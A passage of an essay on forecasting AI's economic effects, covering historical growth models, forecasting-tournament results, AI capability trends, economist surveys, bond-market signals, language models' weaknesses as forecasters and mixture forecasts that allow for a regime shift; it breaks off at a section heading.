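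Forecasters who accept the comparison still have to choose which technology to compare AI with. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it made research more productive.

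Philippon doubts that even a microscope changes growth permanently. The microscope leads to new molecules and then better health, but those molecules don't help anyone build the next microscope. Growth by a constant percentage requires each discovery to make the next one larger. He can hardly imagine this happening in services "short of a true AI revolution".

The main objection to the comparison with steam and electricity is that those technologies could not design better versions of themselves, while AI can do some of the work of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the limits on AI's effects mostly lie outside the AI system, in the difficulty of building products, changing organisations and reforming institutions, so better technical design will not remove them. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely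 wrong than slightly wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called their framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. A forecaster can therefore accept nearly all of their argument and still need a separate estimate of the chance of a discontinuity.

### World output since the beginning of farming

The economist Robin Hanson treats economic history as a sequence of growth modes. In his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. The move to farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and the move to industry about 60-fold. If AI brought another speed-up of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

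David Roodman's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy replaces the separate modes with a single rule, in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = a × (output)^B

Roodman fitted this rule, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Output that grows this way reaches infinity on a particular date, and the median date in Roodman's model was 2047. He did not expect infinite output, but took the result as a sign that the economy had been unstable for most of its history.

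The American record overlaps with the last part of this one. The table uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | about 5,000 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 480 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 38 years |
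| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1973–2003 | 3.2% | 22 years |

The United States produced about a fifth of the world's output in the final period, so the table's figures include its growth. From 1950 onwards, output rose almost eightfold while growth slowed, which suggests a stable or declining growth rate. Over the whole table, growth rose more than 200-fold as output rose almost 400-fold, which suggests acceleration. The two camps mostly disagree about where the sample should begin. Part of the acceleration comes from population growth, which the American figure excludes, but growth in British income per person also sped up several times over the longer period.

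Roodman's rule fits recent decades badly. Under the rule, the time left until infinite output is 1 / (B × current growth rate). With actual growth of about 3 percent, that is about 60 years. A date 28 years after the end of the data would require growth of about 6.5 percent, about twice the actual rate.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a rule of this type to two thousand years of world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, but the true figure was about 6.1 billion. When the predicted date passed last month, the population was about 8.3 billion. The formula worked while larger populations produced more food and ideas, which let them grow faster still. It stopped working when people in richer countries chose to have fewer children.

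The same change probably explains why world output stopped accelerating. People who expect AI to restart the acceleration argue that a richer economy could again add researchers quickly, by building computers that run AI researchers. This is reasonable, but it depends on what AI will be able to do. The old data show only that such a feedback can raise growth while it works.

The early data are also poor, since no one measured output in 1000 BC. AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps. If Hanson is right that there were separate jumps, the record contains only two or three of them.

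### Past predictions of AI, and trends in AI

Earlier predictions about human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions in 2012 and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Someone who anchors on these predictions will heavily discount any new date, and Tom Davidson has used the long run of failures to estimate the probability that human-level AI arrives in a given year.

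Past predictions of transformative AI cannot include a success until it arrives, so a record of complete failure was certain in advance. The predictions were also often wrong because they were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a computer beat the champion in 1997. Early forecasters had a tiny fraction of today's computing power, so their failures are weak evidence about forecasts that depend on the amount of computing power available.

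Such forecasts extrapolate trends in AI itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy compared the likely future supply of computing power with estimates of how much would be needed to train a transformative model. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

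METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour. A month of work (167 hours) is 7.4 doublings longer, so the trend would reach it in mid-2029.

These trends are the most direct evidence about AI, but they can stop. Epoch AI found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million model would be followed ten years later by one costing more than $600 billion. Trends in ability also don't measure economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology were remarkably accurate, but note that his predictions about its social effects were not.

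### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence for starting from base rates comes from forecasting tournaments. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly geopolitical and less than a year ahead. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

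The organisers scored forecasts by their squared distance from what happened, so lower scores are better. Random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year, and the best volunteer scored 0.14. The team also gave a randomly chosen group about an hour of training in base rates, averaging and common biases, and this group was more accurate in all four years. Volunteers noted which principles they had used in each forecast, and only the use of comparison classes correlated significantly and positively with accuracy.

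The random assignment shows that the whole training package helped, but the evidence for comparison classes in particular is only a correlation. In Tetlock's earlier and smaller tournament, from 1987 to 2003, many experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple rules, including rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem fairly predictable up to two years ahead and much less so after five, so the tournaments did not test anything like a forecast of transformative AI.

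### The dispute over the outside view

Two years later, Kokotajlo was more critical. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he argued that people interested in AI used the term for at least eight different things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put Cotra's model on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

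Kokotajlo thought this was dangerous in practice, because the tournaments had given reference classes a good reputation and people were trusting the other methods because of it. He approved of every method on his list in some situations, but wanted people to name the one they were using. His essay opens with someone's claim that forecasters must use the outside view because no one has ever seen an AI takeoff, a rapid rise to far greater abilities. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because base rates would be most useful if there had been many takeoffs.

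Garfinkel replied that most methods on the list rely on patterns rather than a model of causes. Even suspicion of strange ideas uses a reference class, because most strange claims turn out to be false. He thought intellectuals generally neglect such reasoning, partly because a causal argument is more satisfying and shows off more knowledge. His example was the argument that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI would arrive when computers matched a human brain. Nick Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, and Hans Moravec had claimed around 1990 that it had recently arrived. Garfinkel thought that a forecaster who knew this should have given the newer argument less weight.

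Another objection is "reference class tennis", in which each side counters the other's reference class with one that suits it better. Garfinkel replied that Tetlock's volunteers also had many classes to choose from for any political event, with little more than intuition to guide them, and base rates still helped. He conceded that the problem might be far larger elsewhere, but added that people who predict complex events without base rates often do so badly that even a mediocre base rate is an improvement. Kokotajlo agreed with him about the tournaments. They still disagreed about whether the term "outside view" does harm and how far Tetlock's results extend to the looser methods.

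### Testing both sides on prices

The cases of share prices and energy support Kokotajlo's call for precision. In 1996, a forecaster relying only on the past could have predicted that CAPE would return to its old average, that it would not change, or that shares would earn their usual return. The first forecast implied a large fall in prices, and the other two did not. Calling any of them "the outside view" would not have helped a listener choose between them.

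Forecasts of energy prices show how much the choice matters. Bernard and colleagues compared methods that all used only past prices, but for gas a straight trend was typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 and a curved trend by a factor of 3.8.

Two examples also support Garfinkel's defence. The old trend in iron ore prices proved a better guide than Grantham's plausible causal story about scarcity. Way and colleagues based their solar forecasts on 50 or more technologies, which form a reference class in the strict sense, with data and a record of forecast errors.

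But Garfinkel's argument from the tournaments depends on quick feedback. Volunteers who answered hundreds of questions in four years could learn which reference classes worked. Interest-rate forecasters faced a single drift that lasted four decades, and the Congressional Budget Office changed its method only near the end. An economic transformation would give feedback only once. The reference classes for AI also produce a much wider range of forecasts, from output rising by about half in 40 years to output doubling every few weeks. Base rates still help by ruling out careless confidence, but the tournaments are little evidence that intuition will pick the right one.

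The price cases suggest that it is better to choose an anchor by asking what produced a past pattern and whether that cause still operates. The table applies this test to AI.

| Past | What produced the pattern | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| American growth of about 2 percent | People found new ideas at a fairly steady pace | AI does much of the research |
| Decades of delay with earlier technologies | Firms had to reorganise and train people | AI does much of the reorganising, or works without it |
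| Accelerating world output | Output supported more people, who had more ideas | Already changed when birth rates fell; AI researchers could restore it |
| Failed predictions of human-level AI | Computers were too weak and methods too limited | More computing power and better methods |
| Rapid AI trends | Companies spent more each year on chips and research | Investors stop paying, or supplies run short |

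The choice of whether to anchor a forecast to trends in American growth, earlier technologies or world output depends largely on whether AI can do the work of researchers and managers. Evidence on that question should therefore change a forecast more than another century of growth data would.

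## How forecasts anchored to the past have done on AI so far

It is too early to score forecasts of an economic transformation, but many shorter-term predictions about AI can now be checked. Most of those underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Forecasts that the economy would keep growing at about its usual pace have held up so far.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.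 The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

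The experts did better, but it is hard to say by how much. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of large language models. If they count as one event, the ratio is about 2.5 (24.6 / 9.7), which is modest evidence in the experts' favor.

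The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there, unlike in AI, their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

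Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts and may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A rule can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail on the few questions where something changes fast.

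The tournament's results don't show who is right about the longer run, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Those views differed a great deal, as did forecasts about artificial general intelligence. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists, and the AI experts gave 9 percent.

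### Why the forecasts were too low

The superforecasters' written arguments only partly support blaming their low forecasts on base rates. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, summarises what the teams wrote about when advanced AI would arrive, a broader subject than the four tests. Those who expected a late arrival argued that scaling laws, the regularities by which AI models improve as developers add data and computing power, might break down. This is an argument about causes rather than base rates. Some also thought their more optimistic colleagues gave too much weight to recent progress and too little to the longer record. In her summary of the arguments about AI risk, Hadshar adds that teams cited the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI, which is a base rate in the strict sense.

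The forecasts of training costs were more clearly anchored to the past. Participants who expected costs to stay low argued that the most expensive training runs had cost about $10 million for several years, that the growth others saw could not last, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. The first argument amounts to a forecast of no change, and the second to a forecast that a trend will end. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 soon proved wrong.

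Superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on how the organisers asked. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15 percent in a year. The organisers also put superforecasters' predictions about computing costs, spending and better algorithms into Ajeya Cotra's model, which gave about 35 percent. The two figures use different definitions, and the second relies on Cotra's estimate of how much computing power a transformative model needs. Still, the nearly tenfold gap suggests that superforecasters were more sceptical when asked directly about economic upheaval than when asked about the factors that could produce it.

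*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews another test, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters could learn from their mistakes. They underestimated progress on MATH and similar benchmarks so badly that the results fell in the far tail of their predictions. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. A forecaster with a strong prior that progress will be slow adjusts only gradually, much as Farmer and colleagues' ideal learner did with interest rates.

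People who already believed in fast progress made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
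| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
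| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A no-change forecast would have been worse for every measure except the last. Among the tests, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI's reading of the written explanations suggests this was partly because people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend.

Forecasts that extended the trend underestimated revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so accurately forecasting next year's test scores is weak evidence of having the right date for their arrival.

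### Has AI progress sped up?

AI capability has no long-run mean to return to. Forecasts are usually anchored to the speed of improvement, so a lasting change in that speed would make them go wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale, with GPT-5 at about 150; METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, an index of small machine-learning problems.

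Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, using only the earlier data, and checked which best predicted later results. A single straight line did worse than several accelerating curves for three of the four measures. The best fit used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained models for its restricted format, but WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a break reliably.

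The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This lets developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on a very large scale. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

Forecasts of AI task length depend heavily on which growth rate is extrapolated. The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025 is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026, according to the forum post *METR time horizons*, task length was growing about tenfold a year. Extrapolated from March 2025, the faster rate would bring month-long tasks in mid-2027 instead of mid-2029. The post forecast that growth would revert to a slower mean in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up too large a share of spending on computing power to keep growing faster than the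 rest.

A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread by the blogger of that name, gives a less dramatic reading of the index. The leading score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI's models sped up, and its growth was roughly steady before and after. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and then took the lead. Some people saw this second break as a sign that AI coding tools were accelerating AI research. But the leading score's growth rate had doubled only once. The blogger therefore suggests that a single shift reached the two companies at different times, because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

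The largest apparent break came in February 2026, in pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, which is what developers first train it to do. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. OpenAI made the figures public only in November, when its chief scientist published them for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

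The steep line could reflect a new regime or a one-off catch-up. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Two years of research and unused computing power would then have produced their gains within a few months. If so, the steep line joins an unusually slow period to a catch-up burst, and extending it would repeat the mistake of treating an oil spike as permanent. The data cannot yet distinguish the two explanations, since they cover 13 models from one company, only a few of them released after the break. More models on the steep line over the next year would be evidence against the catch-up theory.

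Pretraining loss also measures only part of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 22 points higher, at 149, largely because of its extra reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss helps to predict a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect later training.

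A capability measure can also stay on trend when something underneath it has changed. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's researchers noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index did not. They suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use long answers. METR has also warned that its tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains in the skills that AI research requires, and say these gains are getting harder to measure. A test that models have nearly mastered can show steady or slowing progress even when the real pace has risen.

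### What economists expect

Economists expect much of this progress to continue but expect it to have little effect on economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies and policy institutes, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run.

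Respondents also estimated how likely each of three descriptions was to best fit AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the moderate case a 47 percent chance and the rapid case 14 percent, leaving 39 percent for the slow one.

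The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the last ten-year period in which the United States grew faster than that was 1992 to 2001. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and AI to cause about half of the decline.

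A rough calculation shows why the 14 percent hardly affects the overall forecast. If growth is 3.5 percent in the rapid case and 2.5 percent on average, growth in the other cases must be

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86 = 2.3 percent

The rapid case therefore adds less than 0.2 points to the average. Doubling its probability to 28 percent would raise the average only to about 2.7 percent. If the probability stayed at 14 percent but growth in the rapid case were 10 percent, the figure in the definition METR cites, the average would rise to 3.4 percent. These inputs are medians and may not average out exactly, but the results agree with the survey's own analysis. Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for the long-run economy differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

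The economists' reasons for expecting little change were mostly based on the past, such as historical growth rates and the decades that earlier general-purpose technologies took to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population and limits on energy, chips and construction. Some noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but no economy has had machines that surpass people at most tasks either, so the record is weak evidence about growth under the rapid case. The economists seem to have recognised this, since their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 in that case ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent, far wider than in their overall forecasts.

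Published economic models are even further apart. Karger and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term with the OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in highly exposed countries. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which machines do almost all work and productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year.

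The economy has so far stayed within its normal range, with growth about average as of May 2026, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Revenue has grown very quickly at the companies that sell AI, but three of them together were earning only $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025, about 0.1 percent of American output. Signs of change are easier to find in particular jobs. An American study that Karger and colleagues cite found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. A Danish study found similar falls but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may be responsible.

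None of this yet shows that the economists are right, since most of their forecasts are for 2030 and 2050.

### What bond prices say about AI

Investors have more at stake than survey respondents, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three researchers in economics, proposed using bond prices to find out what they expect. Their argument, first published as a forum post and later as an academic paper, rests on a standard equation:

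r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

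The prospect of human extinction would have the same effect, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that real rates should be high whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. Yet the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a rate of −2.4 percent. Either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades, or they had mispriced long-term bonds and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

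Uncertainty weakens the signal in interest rates because a bond is worth most to its owner in futures where people stay relatively poor, so investors give those futures extra weight. Suppose transformative AI has a probability p of arriving within T years, and that its arrival would make repayment worth almost nothing to the lender, who would be either very rich or dead. The price of a T-year bond then falls by the fraction p, and its gross yearly rate rises by a factor of (1 − p)^(−1/T). The table applies this to the 3 percent rate from the example.

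| Chance of transformative AI before repayment | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

A 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years would push real interest rates far above any in Chow and colleagues' data, which never exceed 5 percent. This supports their view that investors firmly reject the shortest timelines. But a 10 percent chance within 30 years would add less than half a percentage point. The equation also puts the ordinary rate at 3 percent, when the actual 30-year rate was 1.6 percent, and that 1.4-point error is larger than the effect of a 10 percent chance. Ageing populations and demand for safe assets have also moved real rates by more than a 10 percent chance would.

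Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries, with data going back to 1985 at the earliest. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. On their simple fit, the US ten-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6 percent a year, almost the same as the median in the later survey. They acknowledge that the observations overlap and that growth in the four countries moves together. The longer history that Gamber reviewed gives the link less support, since growth and real rates were only weakly related before the Second World War.

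They also argue that if only a few people became rich, their expectations would still strongly affect bond prices, which reflect investors in proportion to their wealth. A stronger objection is that an investor who is sure that AI will bring either abundance or extinction gains little from being right once it happens. The bet pays well only if other investors change their minds first, so traders who expect transformative AI have a weak incentive to correct the price. This makes bond markets a worse guide to transformative AI than to next year's inflation.

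A later paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), studied how American bond yields moved around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. According to the equation, this means investors responded to the releases by expecting slower growth, or by thinking extinction or abundance less likely, which is the opposite of what a believer in transformative AI would predict. But the evidence is weak, because there were few releases and many other things moved bond prices in those two years.

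Subtracting CBO's inflation forecast from the ten-year yield gives a real rate of about 1.8 percent at the end of 2025, little changed from three years earlier. Vanguard's strategists wrote in September 2026 that yields were rising, but the oil shock and government deficits could explain the rise without any change in beliefs about AI.

### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters increasingly ask AI systems for help, and these systems make their own mistakes in using the past. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review based largely on tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, finds that AI systems forecast better than the public but worse than the best human forecasters. They are weak in the situation this section has described, where a quantity grows ever faster and may suddenly stop, but their average scores don't show this weakness.

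In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models series of past numbers and asked for a range of future values. One experiment used 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them. The models saw the first 60 steps and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Merrill and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where +1 would mean that the most capable models forecast best and −1 that they forecast worst.

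| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with sudden falls | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| American measles seasons, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The more capable models did worse when growth had been accelerating before a sudden fall, because they detected the pattern and extended it further. The low end of their forecast ranges stayed about the same, while the high end rose with the projected curve to far above what happened. They did better when the earlier growth had been steady, so sudden falls alone did not cause the problem. They were also usually better at short horizons. For measles, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64 two weeks ahead and turned negative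 only after about eight weeks.

Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation cases because growth had broken down in them, and that selection would exaggerate the problem. The measles data avoid this bias because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The effect did not appear for influenza, which rises less explosively.

Many tests of AI forecasting would miss this weakness because they use yes-or-no questions. A model that forecasts that cases will probably exceed 1,000 gets the same credit whether its estimate is 2,000 or two billion. In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did worse when Merrill and colleagues scored the whole range of values (−0.42) but better on yes-or-no questions about the same games (+0.45).

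Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid-19 and reduced it for house prices, but did not help with hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but still followed the trend. Its median estimate was about seven million times too high.

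FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes the same model making a subtler version of this mistake. The European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months in 2025, and a forecasting agent built on the model gave a 95 percent chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year, but there was none. The September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to an October deadline, after which there was little reason to act. The agent had found these facts and noted that they might reduce the need for more amendments, but it gave more weight to the pattern.

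In another case, the agent gave a 25 percent chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. Unlike the earlier races, this one was competitive, and about 2.2 million people voted. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, chose these examples from the agents' failures, so they do not show how often such errors occur. However, it reports seeing this error more often than its opposite.

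The epidemic forecasts extended growth too far, and the election forecast expected too little change. In both cases, the model projected the recorded pattern and gave too little weight to what might end it. An AI system asked to extend METR's task lengths or OpenAI's loss curve could make the same mistake, since both have recently accelerated and could stall. The models that Merrill and colleagues tested scored at most 155 on Epoch AI's index, only slightly above GPT-5, and newer ones may do better. But in their data this error was worse in more capable models, so the next model may not avoid it.

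## Building a forecast that allows for a shift

A forecaster who can't tell whether an old average will hold can put both possibilities into one forecast, which statisticians call a mixture:

chance of an outcome = (1 − p) × its chance if the old regime continues + p × its chance if a shift occurs

Here p is the probability of a shift within the forecast period. A forecast of full reversion sets p to zero.

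Suppose p is 14 percent, the average chance that the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave to very rapid AI progress by 2030. Suppose also that growth stays at 2 percent a year if no shift occurs. If a shift would raise growth to 3.5 percent, expected growth is

0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 3.5 = 2.2 percent

If a shift would raise growth to 15 percent, expected growth is 3.8 percent. The median is 2 percent in both cases, as it would be for any probability of a shift below one half. A survey that reports only medians therefore can't distinguish people who think a shift is impossible from people who give it a 40 percent chance. The average can also mislead, because nobody in the example thinks growth of 3.8 percent is likely.

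Compounding widens the gap between the two summaries. After ten years, output is 1.22 times its starting level at 2 percent growth and 4.05 times at 15 percent. With a 14 percent weight on the larger multiple, the average is 1.61, which is equivalent to steady growth of 4.9 percent a year.

### Timing and size

The weight on a shift should grow with the forecast horizon. If the hazard rate is h a year, the chance that a shift has occurred within T years is

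1 − (1 − h)^T

The size of the shift is uncertain too. As with share valuations, a forecaster can be right that a mean has moved without having a reliable estimate of the new one, so the mixture needs to include a wide range of new growth rates.

The next example uses a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, the same as Clancy's total. If a shift comes, growth has a 20 percent chance of falling to 1 percent, a 50 percent chance of rising to 4 percent, a 20 percent chance of rising to 10 percent, and a 10 percent chance of rising to 18 percent. These probabilities are invented. The 4 percent rate is about what a break like those of 1830 and 1933 would produce, the 10 percent rate matches the definition of advanced AI that METR cites, and the 18 percent rate is close to Korinek's model of a fully automated economy. The average new growth rate is 6 percent.

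| Years ahead | Chance a shift has occurred | Expected growth that year | Median growth that year | Chance of growth of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.7% | 2% | 5% |
| 20 | 33% | 3.3% | 2% | 10% |
| 40 | 55% | 4.2% | 2% | 17% |

The median stays at 2 percent for 48 years and then jumps to 4. Someone who read only the median would miss that the chance of growth of at least 10 percent reaches one in ten after about 20 years.

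Expected growth rises by the chance of a shift times the shift's average size, so doubling either has the same effect. Forecasters can't estimate either one well. For ordinary breaks in productivity they can at least count past cases, as Philippon did, but there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to count.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

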